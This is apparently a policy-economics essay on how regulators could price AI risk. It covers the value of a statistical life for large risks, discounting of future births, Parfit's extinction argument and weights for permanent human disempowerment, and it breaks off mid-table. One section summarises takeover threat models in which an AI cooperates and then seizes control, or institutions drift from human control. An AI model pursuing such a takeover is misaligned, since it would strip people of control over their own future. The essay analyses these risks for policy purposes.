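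An agency therefore cannot always price AI in isolation. *Averting catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when society faces several large threats, it should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Suppose the person in the table above faces two independent threats, each with a 10% chance of killing them, and can remove each for $1 million. If only one threat existed, removing it would be worthwhile, since they would pay up to $1.10 million. With both, removing one is still worthwhile, but removing both would leave them $1 million to live on, which by their own preferences is worse than removing neither.

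The effect depends on the cost of averting the threats. A $10 billion rule costs about $29 per American, too little to change anyone's ability to pay for protection against pandemics. A programme costing 15.8% of GDP, the baseline result in Jones's model, would greatly reduce that ability, and the model covers only AI.

### Posner's lower value for a tiny risk

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner once priced human extinction with a VSL a hundred times smaller than the usual one. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law review article about lawsuits against particle colliders, describes his calculation. Posner accepted that wage studies gave a value of about $5 million, but reasoned that the amount people demand does not rise in proportion to the risk. They might want an infinite sum for a 1-in-2 chance of death, and perhaps nothing for a truly minuscule chance. He therefore chose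 $50,000 per life for the collider. He multiplied this by six billion people and doubled the result as a rough allowance for future lives, which gave $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting.

Posner put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year for ten years and calculated an expected loss of $500 million. He estimated the collider's scientific benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. Including the expected loss from disaster, the project had a net loss of $100 million, and he suggested it might not be worth running.

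Johnson objects that a death is equally bad whether it was likely or not. If people demand disproportionately little money to accept tiny risks, he thinks this shows only that they are bad at judging them, and an agency that copies the pattern builds the mistake into its analysis. He also shows that the answer depends heavily on the inputs. With $35,000 per life and research benefits of $350 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider yields a gain of $1.1 billion. His loss figure for that case, $180 trillion, seems to omit Posner's doubling for future lives, but restoring it still leaves a gain of about $0.95 billion. At the unadjusted $5 million per life, the loss from extinction is $30 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it costs $30 billion, far more than the collider could be worth.

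Johnson is right about small risks, but his reasoning would also wrongly rule out a different VSL for large ones. The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for safety, and it can properly change when a risk is large enough that paying to reduce it would use up a person's wealth. That effect disappears as the risk shrinks, and the VSL in the model above approaches a constant. The model gives no basis for Posner's discount, and people in the pill experiment demanded far too much for taking a tiny risk. At $50,000 per life, the running example's benefit would fall from $4.66 trillion to $17 billion, so an agency would need much better evidence than a conjecture to use Posner's figure. His conjecture also concerned a risk of one in a million, and the tournament's forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 are thousands or tens of thousands of times higher.

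### Infinite losses and the dismal theorem

Johnson also tries treating the destruction of the Earth as an infinite loss. The expected cost is then zero if the physicists' "no risk" means a probability of zero, but infinite if it means one in a trillion. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar impasse with a more careful argument about climate change, which he called the dismal theorem.

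Weitzman asked how much consumption society should give up today to have a little more in an uncertain future. The answer depends on how valuable an extra dollar would be in each possible future, weighted by that future's probability. With a risk aversion of 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. If each tenfold deeper collapse is 100 times less likely than the last, every level of collapse adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman showed that this happens whenever the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly enough, which is likely if people must learn about the danger from limited data. Society should then give up an unlimited share of its income to insure against the worst.

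The main reply, made by William Nordhaus among others, is that the infinity depends on a utility function in which satisfaction falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. People whose consumption falls far enough die, and people accept small risks of death for money every day, so they do not treat it as infinitely bad. Martin and Pindyck mention a utility function, proposed by Arrow and Priebsch, that stays bounded at every level of consumption and so keeps the sum finite.

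This reply refutes the infinite result, and an agency that uses a VSL has already accepted it, since the VSL is a finite price for the risk of death. Weitzman's point still partly holds, because the finite answer can depend heavily on where the analyst sets the floor and how likely the worst outcomes are.

### Valuing whole futures instead of lives

Growiec and Prettner don't use the VSL for large risks. They imagine a planner choosing between two futures. In one, people keep control and consumption grows at 1.75% a year forever. In the other, AI takes over and consumption might grow at up to about 30% a year, but there is some probability that everyone dies at once. The planner adds up discounted satisfaction in each future, counting death as zero, and finds the probability of everyone dying at which the two futures are equally good.

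With a risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, that probability is 0.28%. (One sentence of the April 2026 version prints 0.0028%, but the results elsewhere in it confirm 0.28%.) The planner should refuse any larger gamble. The result changes enormously with risk aversion:

| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any chance short of certainty |
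| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When the coefficient of relative risk aversion is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth adds little to an already comfortable life. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5 because most estimates for individuals exceed 1, but they warn that nobody knows whether this parameter also governs humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

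The assumed level of consumption at which living is no better than being dead matters about as much. Their figures come out exactly if consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. If the 47,000 is in dollars per person, the level is one dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or roughly $20 million, while the Health Department uses $611,000. If the level is $1,000 a year instead, a year of life is worth about $550,000, close to the official value, and the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 9%. Because the 0.28% rests on a valuation of life more than thirty times higher than the one agencies use, it is not a more rigorous substitute for the VSL.

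Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk. Even with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year forever, and about 25% at the 3% discount rate and 30% growth. The calculation assumes a risk aversion of 1, so it does not have the problem just described.

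They present this as what even Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the danger would justify, but the two 1% risks apply only after AI has taken over. Their own illustration of LeCun's view gives a takeover only a 0.5% chance. Weighting the 25% by that chance gives roughly 0.125% of consumption. That is still a large sum, about $25 billion a year for the United States if consumption is around $20 trillion, but it is far less than a tenth or a quarter of consumption.

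Houlden (2021), in *Existential Risk and Pandemic Preparedness Spending*, applied a similar method to pandemics. On his best-guess assumptions, allowing for the possibility that a pandemic ends humanity raised society's willingness to pay to prevent pandemics by 6 to 10%. He calls the work a numerical experiment because the answer depends so much on values he had to choose. Methods that value whole futures are right for deciding whether to accept a large chance of extinction, but their results are too sensitive to the values chosen to replace the VSL in an ordinary rule.

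### Which rules the ordinary VSL can price

The tournament forecasts show which cases an agency is likely to meet. The table assumes a person alive today faces the whole risk to 2100 and uses the logarithmic model to estimate how far willingness to pay falls below the VSL figure.

| What the rule achieves | Cut in each person's risk | Shortfall from the VSL figure |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of the superforecasters' risk | 0.06 to 0.21 points | 0.1% to 0.5% |
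| Removes a tenth of the AI experts' risk | 0.39 to 1.2 points | 0.9% to 2.7% |
| Removes all of the superforecasters' risk | 0.56 to 2.1 points | 1.3% to 4.7% |
| Removes all of the AI experts' risk | 3.9 to 12 points | 8% to 23% |

The Health Department's range for the VSL extends about 50% above and below its central value, so a shortfall of a few per cent hardly matters. The ordinary VSL is defensible for a cut of up to about 1 percentage point in each person's risk of death. Between 1 and 10 points, an agency should show a lower figure that reflects what people could afford. Beyond 10 points, it should not use the VSL at all.

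These limits apply to each person's risk, so the endpoint affects how soon a rule reaches them. Cutting the probability of extinction by 1 percentage point cuts everyone's risk by 1 point. If a catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of the population, its probability can fall by 10 points before anyone's own risk falls by 1. The limits also apply to the combined effect of all the rules. If ten AI rules each cut the risk of extinction by 1 point, an agency that priced them one at a time would stay within the range every time, but the government as a whole would have overstated the benefit by about a quarter.

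## The case for treating extinction as more than the sum of its deaths

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was a much greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, although it involves about a hundredth as many deaths and most people would expect the opposite. His reason, quoted in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden 2023), is that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If 1% survive and rebuild, nearly all of human history may still lie ahead, and extinction would prevent it.

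An agency that counts only deaths reaches the opposite ranking. At the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life, the deaths of 99% of Americans would be a loss of about $4.61 quadrillion. The deaths of the remaining 3.4 million would add $47 trillion, or about 1% as much.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, put Parfit's thought into economic form in a May 2026 lecture, published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He measures social welfare as a stream over time:

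**W = E[ ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c(t)) × S(t) dt ]**

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction people get from their consumption at time *t*, *ρ* is the discount rate, and E is the expected value. *S* equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A war or a depression lowers *c* for some years, and then the economy recovers. Extinction sets *S* to 0 permanently, which removes all later satisfaction from the total.

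The formula goes beyond a count of deaths only if the stream includes people born later. Jones's baseline model of AI spending also ends the stream at extinction, but it counts only the years that people now alive would have lived. Toby Ord includes future people too. He pictures the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, with the area under it as the value of the whole future. An ordinary disaster dents the curve, while extinction removes all of it from that point on. Ord therefore thinks that even a very small yearly risk justifies substantial spending now, and his own estimate of the risk from AI is large.

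### Calculations that include future people

The economist Jason Matheny made an early attempt to quantify this in 2007. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (Tseng, Chen and Hwang, 2025) summarises his method. He considered a programme that would halve the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last about 1.8 million years in all, as long as its relative *Homo erectus*, and he saw no need to discount future lives. He estimated that the benefits would far exceed the cost.

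Matheny also showed that the case for asteroid defence did not depend on this long future. Even if humanity were going to die out within a generation, ordinary values of a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year, he wrote, according to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020). The United States was then spending about $4 million a year on detection. Most of the justified spending must be for asteroids too small to end humanity, because those large enough to threaten extinction strike only about once in 150 million years. Even if every such impact killed all eight billion people, at $13.7 million per death, the expected loss would be only about $730 million a year.

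Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, updated Matheny's work and priced asteroid detection under two endpoints. Since the 1990s, astronomers have tracked more than 95% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, for about $600 million. Newberry assumes a 1-in-20 chance that early detection would avert the damage, and a 1% chance that an impact by an object 10 kilometres wide would cause extinction. The last row of the table applies his method to the eight billion people alive now.

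| Endpoint | Chance of impact per century | Expected lives lost in an impact | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of 1–10 km kills a quarter of humanity | 1 in 5,000 | 1.9 billion | $31,600 |
| Object over 10 km, 1% chance of extinction, future people included, all on Earth | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 trillion | $18,000 |
| The same, with people spread across the Solar System | 1 in 1.5 million | 10^25 | About $1 per 500 million lives |
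| The same, people now alive only | 1 in 1.5 million | 80 million | $225 million |

If an agency priced only the extinction risk and counted only living people, it would reject the programme, because $225 million is far above any official VSL. If it included future people, the programme's benefits would appear to vastly exceed its costs, but by how much would depend on a guess about space settlement. If it priced the smaller impacts, the programme would clearly pass without any assumption about the distant future.

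Tseng and colleagues estimate the gain from halving all extinction risk that is at least partly human-made, including risk from AI, between 2026 and 2125. They apply no discounting, hold the population at 8.4 billion, and assume that humanity could otherwise last another 1.6 million years. They convert experts' published statements into a range of annual risk from 0.07% to 1.5%. Halving the risk for a century then adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival, or 296 billion to 412 billion years of life. They value each year of life at world output per person, about $13,138.

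Their text gives two dollar ranges for the same result, $1,315–1,831 trillion and $3,582–4,988 trillion. The higher range fits their inputs better, since 296 billion life-years at $13,138 each come to about $3,900 trillion. The lower range would imply a world economy of about $37 trillion, a third of its present size.

A gain of 35 to 49 years is small for a model that covers 1.6 million years because, in the model, the risk returns permanently to its old level in 2126. At an annual risk of 0.8%, humanity can expect to last only about 127 more years, so most of the 1.6 million years hardly affect the result. Under this assumption, halving the risk for a hundred years can never add more than about fifty years. If the danger instead vanished after 2125, halving it would raise the chance of surviving the century from about 45% to 67%, and the expected gain would be roughly 350,000 years. Parfit's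 and Ord's arguments need something close to this second assumption, because the expected future is much shorter if the danger lasts indefinitely.

The model also fails at ordinary discount rates. Any rate above 0.0001% a year produces a negative benefit at some levels of risk, partly because the calculation assumes that extinction occurs within the 1.6 million years. Without that assumption, discounting works normally. For example, halving an annual risk of 0.8% is worth about 41 years of world output with no discounting, 3 years at a 3% rate and 0.7 years at 7%.

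### What the official discount rates leave of the future

About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. If an agency values each of them at the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million, extinction removes $49.3 trillion of value every year from then on. The present value of a constant yearly loss that never ends is the yearly loss divided by the discount rate, so at 3% the lost births come to about $1.6 quadrillion. The deaths of the 340 million people now alive in the United States come to $4.66 quadrillion.

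| Discount rate | Value of all future births | Increase over counting deaths alone | 0.1-point cut in extinction risk, deaths and births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $0.7 quadrillion | 15% | $5.4 trillion |
| 3% | $1.6 quadrillion | 35% | $6.3 trillion |
| 1% | $4.9 quadrillion | 106% | $9.6 trillion |
| None, for 1.6 million years | $79,000 quadrillion | 1.7 million per cent | $79,000 trillion |

The percentages stay the same whenever the disaster comes, because the agency discounts the deaths and the later births back from the same date. Under the two official rates, future generations add a modest amount, mostly from people who would have been born soon after the disaster. At 3%, half of that amount comes from the first 24 years of births, and everyone born more than a century after the disaster adds $86 trillion, less than 2% of the value of the people alive now. At 7%, those later generations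 add less than $1 trillion.

The 2003 Circular A-4 allows an agency to add a lower, positive discount rate as a sensitivity test when a rule affects later generations, so an agency could use the 1% row there. The result also depends on whether the VSL rises with incomes. If the VSL grows by 1.117% a year, as the Health Department assumes, the births are worth about $2.6 quadrillion at 3%. At 1%, the total has no limit, because the value of each birth grows faster than discounting reduces it.

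Leigh objects to applying commercial rates to lives. At 5% a year, he points out, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all eight billion people alive today. At the Circular's 3%, a person who lived 500 years ago would be worth about 2.6 million people now. But Johannesson and Johansson found in 1996 that people, when asked, discounted lives saved a hundred years later at 8% a year, more than either official rate. If benefits are supposed to reflect what citizens want, this finding gives the Circular some support, though probably few of them would accept the conclusion about Columbus.

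Reducing extinction risk can be worth the cost even when discounting greatly reduces the value of future benefits. Leigh cites a 2017 study of biological risks by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who found that discount rates of 1% to 5% cut the benefits by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. At 5%, saving a year of life still cost $1,300 to $52,000, which is competitive with ordinary health spending in rich countries.

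### Whether people who never exist can lose anything

The births example counts each missing birth as a death, but a VSL does not measure the value of a birth. Someone who does not exist has no money to trade for safety and no risk of death to reduce. The $13.7 million is therefore a placeholder that an agency could not claim to have observed. Tseng and colleagues avoid the VSL by using output per person, but this is no better grounded as a price for existence. Output per person is also only about 1/46 of the $611,000 that the Health Department uses for a year of life.

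The technical difficulty comes with a more basic disagreement about whether the lives that extinction prevents are a loss to price at all. On person-affecting views, an outcome is better only if it is better for some particular person. Extinction is terrible for everyone it kills, but on these views nobody is worse off for never having been conceived. On the total view, which Parfit's comparison relies on, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, so every additional good life is a gain.

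Leigh finds it hard to believe that further good lives have no value. He notes that parents imagine the lives of their great-great-grandchildren and that citizens talk about being good ancestors. This is good evidence that living people care about who comes after them, and an agency can already count that concern through willingness to pay. But it doesn't show that the unborn themselves lose something, which the births example assumes.

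The total view would also commit an agency to conclusions it would not want in other analyses. If a missing birth costs $13.7 million, a rule that made contraception cheaper and led to 1,000 fewer births a year would cost $13.7 billion a year. An agency that counted missing births only for extinction would have to explain why. It could say that a smaller generation still leaves successors, while extinction leaves none. But then the loss is the end of humanity, which the number of missing births doesn't measure.

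The discount rate almost entirely determines how much the dispute matters. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, starts from 7.6 billion living people who would each lose an average of 32.5 years, for a total of 247 billion years of life. A steady population of 8.4 billion over 1.6 million years would live about 54,000 times as many. Without discounting, the choice between the two views therefore determines nearly all of the total. It changes the American total by 35% at a 3% discount rate and by 15% at 7%, both of which are less than the uncertainty in the VSL.

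Public opinion gives the total view limited support. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) put versions of Parfit's comparison to 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents thought that society should prevent extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that leaves a few survivors. More found it uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species or prompted them to think about long-term consequences. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026) reports surveys in the United States and China, in which respondents wanted governments to spend much more on preventing extinction. They ranked it alongside healthcare, poverty and education, and typically said that its probability would have to reach about 30% before it should be the top priority. The median American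 put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. An agency could cite these answers as evidence that citizens would pay something for humanity's survival beyond their own safety, but the surveys do not show how much.

The legal position is also doubtful. The 2003 circular focuses on US citizens and residents, and a person who is never born will be neither. OMB did write that society must give some consideration to the interests of future citizens, who cannot take part in today's decisions. That fits a rule on nuclear waste, which affects people who will exist with or without the rule, but the circular gives no instruction about people who will exist only if the rule succeeds. Leigh calls the unborn "unrepresented stakeholders" and accepts that their interests enter policy only through the values of people now alive. An agency could follow the same principle by leaving future births out of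 its main total and reporting them separately, with the assumptions stated.

### The charge of unlimited sacrifice

Without discounting, valuing future lives can lead to the extreme costs to living citizens that Shulman and Thornley warn about. Newberry mentions a possible future of 10^27 lives within the Solar System. At $13.7 million a life, cutting the risk of losing that future by about 1 in 500 billion billion would justify giving up a year of US GDP.

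Shulman and Thornley also criticise Matheny for comparing the cost of saving a year of life, with future generations included, to the thresholds that governments use for ordinary spending. Those thresholds reflect what people will pay for a limited number of life-years, mostly their own or their neighbours'. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government would spend more than most of its citizens would accept if it applied these thresholds to every life in the distant future.

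One of the most extravagant estimates appears to combine the loss from extinction with the frequency of a smaller disaster. RealClearScience reports a calculation by the journalist Bryan Walsh that values all present and future lives at just $50,000 each. This makes extinction a loss of $150 quintillion and justifies spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent a cataclysmic asteroid strike. The article calls this preposterous, since it is more than nine times the size of the world economy. But $750 trillion is 1/200,000 of the loss, so the calculation seems to use a rate of one extinction every 200,000 years. Newberry's figures imply one every 15 billion years, since only the largest asteroids threaten extinction and he gives even those a 1% chance of causing it. At that rate, the same loss justifies spending about $10 billion a year.

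Discounting removes the rest of the problem. At a 3% discount rate, the whole American future, including everyone now alive, is worth $6.3 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is worth at most $6.3 billion, compared with $4.7 billion for the deaths alone. The objection that counting future people would demand unlimited sacrifice is therefore decisive at a zero discount rate but has little force at the rates an agency must use.

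### Whether survivors would rebuild

Parfit's ranking also depends on whether the population recovers after the 99% catastrophe. If it never returns to its earlier size, that catastrophe destroys most of the future as well. Alexandrie and Eden tested this with three models of how people decide to have children.

In the oldest model, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster each survivor has more land, grows richer and has more children until the population recovers. This supports Parfit's view, but economists mostly consider the model irrelevant to modern societies, where birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. If social norms set family size instead, a disaster that halves the population leaves it half as large indefinitely. In a standard economic model, named after Gary Becker and Robert Barro, labour shortages raise wages, so parents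 give up more income for time spent with children and may have fewer. With typical inputs, the population partly recovers from losses below 13%, but larger losses grow over time.

A war that destroyed half of all factories along with half of the people would leave wages unchanged, and in the economic models the population would stay at half its former size. Alexandrie and Eden warn against drawing firm conclusions from their calibration, and people's decisions after a collapse might be nothing like those in any of the models. Still, Parfit's argument depends on the assumption that the population would recover.

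If a catastrophe killed 10% of Americans and the population never recovered, a tenth fewer Americans would be born each year forever. At a 3% discount rate, that loss would be $164 trillion, on top of $466 trillion for the deaths. Counting future people adds 35% to the loss, the same proportion as for extinction, so extinction would be ten times as bad as the smaller catastrophe whether or not the agency counted them.

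Discounting at the official rates reverses Parfit's ranking even if the population fully recovers. Suppose the 3.4 million American survivors of the 99% catastrophe grew by 2% a year, with annual births equal to 3% of the population. They would reach 340 million after about 233 years. At a 3% discount rate, all the births their survival makes possible are worth about $127 trillion. Going from 99% dead to everyone dead then costs about $174 trillion, including the last deaths, while going from peace to 99% dead costs $6.1 quadrillion. On these assumptions, Parfit's ranking holds only if the discount rate is below about 0.4%.

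### Folding extinction into the ten-percent catastrophe

An agency that used the ten-percent catastrophe as its only endpoint could not make any of these adjustments. Without a separate probability of extinction, it could not tell how much of the risk came from outcomes that would end all future births.

Under the power-law severity curve, the expected American deaths from AI are worth about $41 trillion using the superforecasters' estimates and about $265 trillion using the experts', before discounting for the date of the disaster. If survivors of smaller disasters recover quickly, only extinction causes a large loss of future births. At a 3% discount rate, those births add $6 trillion to the superforecasters' total and $49 trillion to the experts', or 15% and 19%. At 1%, they add about 50%. Leaving them out would lower an agency's estimate somewhat, but choosing the wrong severity curve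 would cause a larger error.

Using one price for any disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity would also make it hard to compare rules. Suppose one rule cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and another cuts the chance of a disaster that kills exactly a tenth of humanity by the same amount. The analysis would value the two rules equally. If it counted deaths instead, the rule against extinction would be worth ten times as much. If it also counted future births, discounted at 3%, and assumed quick recovery from the smaller disaster, that rule would be worth about 13.5 times as much.

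The difference is greatest for measures that work only in the worst case. A refuge that kept 10,000 Americans alive through a disaster that killed everyone else would prevent extinction but leave the probability of the ten-percent event unchanged, so an analysis using that endpoint would assign it no benefit. Counting only the lives saved, the refuge would be worth about $137 billion if the disaster happened, or roughly $520 million at the superforecasters' 0.38% chance. Nearly all of its value lies in the centuries after the disaster, which the official discount rates reduce to almost nothing. Officials who wanted to give those centuries more weight would need the probability of extinction, which an analysis built on the ten-percent event would not provide.

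## The case for counting permanent disempowerment as a loss

Every total so far has counted people who would die or never be born, but permanent disempowerment could happen without any deaths or prevented births. To price it as a loss, an agency has to say which events the term covers and how bad they would be compared with death.

### Three ways to lose control

AI systems might seize control suddenly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes experts who expect a superintelligent system, one that surpasses the brightest people in every field, to cooperate at first and then carry out a hostile takeover that ends in human extinction or permanent subjugation.

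People might also lose control slowly, without any AI system trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that institutions currently need people. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses depend on people as workers and customers. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, and on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence may do more than elections to keep institutions roughly in line with what people want. If AI systems did most of the work, paid for most of the state through taxes on their output and staffed the police, institutions could drift away from human interests. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because their governments can be less responsive to citizens when they do not rely on taxing them.

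Fixing one institution could weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and shared out the proceeds, people would keep their incomes but would rely for them on a state that no longer depended on its people.

In the remaining case, a few people use AI to rule everyone else permanently. Amadori and colleagues describe some experts who expect the first country to build superintelligence to gain enough military superiority to disarm its rivals easily and then keep its position. Replacing human police and soldiers with AI would also remove the chance that they refuse to fire on a crowd. Amadori and colleagues note that such a state might not remain stable internally, which is a reason to doubt that its rule would be permanent.

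Permanence is also uncertain if disempowerment is gradual. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts of gradual disempowerment, argues that they share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. If the process damaged the economy that pays for AI, progress might stall while people could still recover control.

### Why a count of deaths gives zero

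If nobody dies in any of these three events, a rule that prevented all of them would have the same value under the benefit formula as a rule that had no effect.

A real case could involve both lost influence and deaths. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the absolute case, AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until food and housing became unaffordable. Many people would then die, and Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in extinction. A count of deaths would include those losses but would count the decades of lost influence before them as no loss.

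Surveys rarely separate these cases, and the phrases people use to cover them are often vague. Benthall (2026) takes his title, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, from the AI researcher Samuel Marks, but objects to the words in brackets, asking which outcomes are supposed to be as bad as extinction. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what it threatens (the exposure), and how vulnerable that thing is to the hazard. For extinction, the exposure is human lives. In response to Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI could dominate humanity, Benthall says that domination is "a different Exposure", with its own vulnerability to study.

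His complaint is justified, because an analyst who multiplies the probability of "extinction or similarly bad outcomes" by 340 million deaths has assumed that every such outcome is exactly as bad as death for every American. An agency must therefore define and value domination separately, though it may still be a large loss.

Sienicki and Sienicki use a stricter definition, which counts a loss of influence only if no realistic way of restoring it remains. Handing decisions to machines does not qualify while people can still replace the machines or change their objectives. They also propose a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, but they have not calibrated it, so an agency could not use it to set a price. A score of 0 means that people have no meaningful influence, not that their lives are worth nothing. The scale also does not specify how influence is shared among people, so an agency would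 have to decide whether permanent rule by a small group of humans counts.

### A fraction of a death

The most direct way to price such a loss is a death-equivalent weight, *w*, which is the fraction of a VSL that an agency assigns to a person who suffers a grave loss but does not die. The loss from an event is then:

**loss = (deaths + w × survivors who lose control) × VSL**

Suppose an AI takeover killed a tenth of Americans and permanently subjugated the rest. At *w* = 0, the loss is 34 million deaths, or $466 trillion. At *w* = 0.5, the 306 million survivors count as another 153 million deaths, and the loss is about $2.56 quadrillion.

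Federal transport officials already value injuries as fractions of the value of a statistical life (VSL), as in the 2010 railway rule. The fraction is 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.105 for a serious one and 0.593 for a critical one. At a VSL of $13.7 million, preventing a critical injury is worth about $8.1 million.

The fractions do not include a value for losing control over one's government, though. They describe medical harm to one person in a society that otherwise functions normally, where hospitals, relatives and insurers can help. If the whole population lost control at once, there would be no unaffected people to help. Permanent disempowerment would also pass to people's children, whereas an injury ends when the injured person dies.

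Health economists use a similar method, the quality-adjusted life year. They give a year in full health a value of 1 and a year in poorer health a smaller value, often by asking people how much life they would give up to be well. If someone values ten years with a condition the same as eight years in full health, each year with the condition has a value of 0.8. If a year of life without political control had a value of 0.9, each person would lose the equivalent of a tenth of every remaining year, and *w* would be about 0.1.

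This method can handle a gradual loss, because the value can fall a little each year. But the standard questionnaires cover health problems such as pain, limited mobility and anxiety. People who were healthy, comfortable and powerless would score close to 1, so the method would again count almost no loss, which is the problem the weight was meant to fix. The agency would need new questions about political freedom, and no agreed set exists.

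### What the Justice Department did about prison rape

The Justice Department has priced sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile centres, a grave non-fatal harm that also violates people's rights. The Prison Rape Elimination Act told the department to set national standards for preventing this abuse. The *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) estimated that full compliance would cost $468.5 million a year and that more than 209,400 people had been victims in 2008.

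The department priced the most serious abuse of adults in two ways. One used a 2001 national survey by Mark Cohen and others, which asked people whether they would vote for a proposal that charged every household in their community a set amount to prevent one in ten crimes of a given type. Researchers can turn the answers into a price per crime. For example, if 100,000 households would each pay $100 for a programme that would prevent 32 rapes, the community values preventing each rape at $312,500. Cohen's result, adjusted for inflation, was about $310,000.

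The other method estimated how much money would compensate a victim afterwards. It added the costs of medical and mental health care to the sums juries had awarded for pain and suffering, which gave $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a young person in custody. These values are about 5.3% and 7.4% of the Department of Transportation's 2012 VSL of $9.1 million, and the first method's value is about 3.4%.

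Using the compensation method, the Department of Justice calculated that ending all such abuse would be worth at least $52 billion a year. It did not claim that the rule would achieve this, but used break-even analysis to show that the standards would pay for themselves if they reduced the number of victims by about 1,671 a year, or 0.8%. Other ways of counting victims and valuing the harm raised that number to at most 2,329.

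The department left the political part of the harm out of the dollar total. One organisation proposed doubling the survey figure because the government has a special duty to people it locks up. Officials accepted that prison rape has a constitutional dimension that other rape lacks, and that society might value protecting constitutional rights, but they left the figure unchanged because they had no evidence for any particular increase. They described rights and human dignity in words and called these values "paramount". They also put no dollar value on the fear of prisoners who were never assaulted or the worry of prisoners' families.

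Those unpriced parts would be most of the loss from disempowerment. The department could price an assault because it happens to an identifiable person and courts regularly decide how much money such a person should receive. Those awards require institutions outside the harm that survive to pay and enforce them. If everyone permanently lost control of those institutions, there would be no court to make an award. The 3.4% and 5.3% are therefore examples of an agency pricing a grave harm under uncertainty, but an agency should not use them as values of *w*.

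### Asking people about disempowerment directly

An agency could adapt Cohen's method and ask Americans what they would pay to lower the chance of permanent disempowerment. If the average person would pay a certain amount for a given cut in the chance, the weight follows from:

**w = payment ÷ (cut in probability × VSL)**

At a VSL of $13.7 million, a cut of 0.06 percentage points in a person's risk of death is worth $8,220. If people would pay an average of $2,000 for the same cut in the risk of disempowerment, *w* is about 0.24.

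Survey answers to such questions can be unreliable, because people often offer similar amounts for very different reductions in risk. If they would also pay $2,000 for a cut of 0.6 points, *w* would be about 0.024, a tenth as much, even though their views about disempowerment had not changed. The agency could instead ask people to compare risks without using dollars. Someone who values preventing a 1% chance that everybody dies as much as preventing a 4% chance of permanent subjugation has a *w* of 0.25. This also avoids the problem that richer people can pay more.

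Either version would need a precise description of the event. Cohen's survey did not define rape or tell respondents how common or harmful it was, so the Department of Justice could not use the results to price its less serious categories of abuse. The problem would be worse for "disempowerment", because one respondent might imagine a comfortable life in a world run by machines and another a police state. The agency should describe each form of disempowerment separately and expect a different weight for each. If a sudden seizure of power, a slow loss of influence and permanent rule by a few were equally likely and had weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8, the average would be 0.5, which would not be the right weight for any of them.

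The timing of researchers' questions also matters. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want, and they expect AI to shape culture. People who grew up without political influence might say they did not miss it. An agency should ask people who still have some control, because cost-benefit analysis is meant to reflect the preferences of the citizens who would pay for the rule.

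### Pricing a 5% estimate

Suppose that extinction is 40% of the 5% median from the AI Impacts surveys, which makes 2 percentage points extinction and 3 points disempowerment without deaths. A rule that removes 0.1 points in the same proportions cuts the chance of extinction by 0.04 points and the chance of disempowerment by 0.06 points. Writing *f* for the share that is extinction, the benefit is:

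**benefit = cut in probability × (f + (1 − f) × w) × population × VSL**

For 340 million Americans and a VSL of $13.7 million, the extinction part is worth about $1.86 trillion and the disempowerment part *w* times $2.79 trillion, before discounting. The table also gives the total for each official fraction, to show how much the answer would change if an agency used it.

| Weight *w* | Origin of the weight | Benefit of the rule |
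|---|---|---|
| 0 | Count of deaths only | $1.9 trillion |
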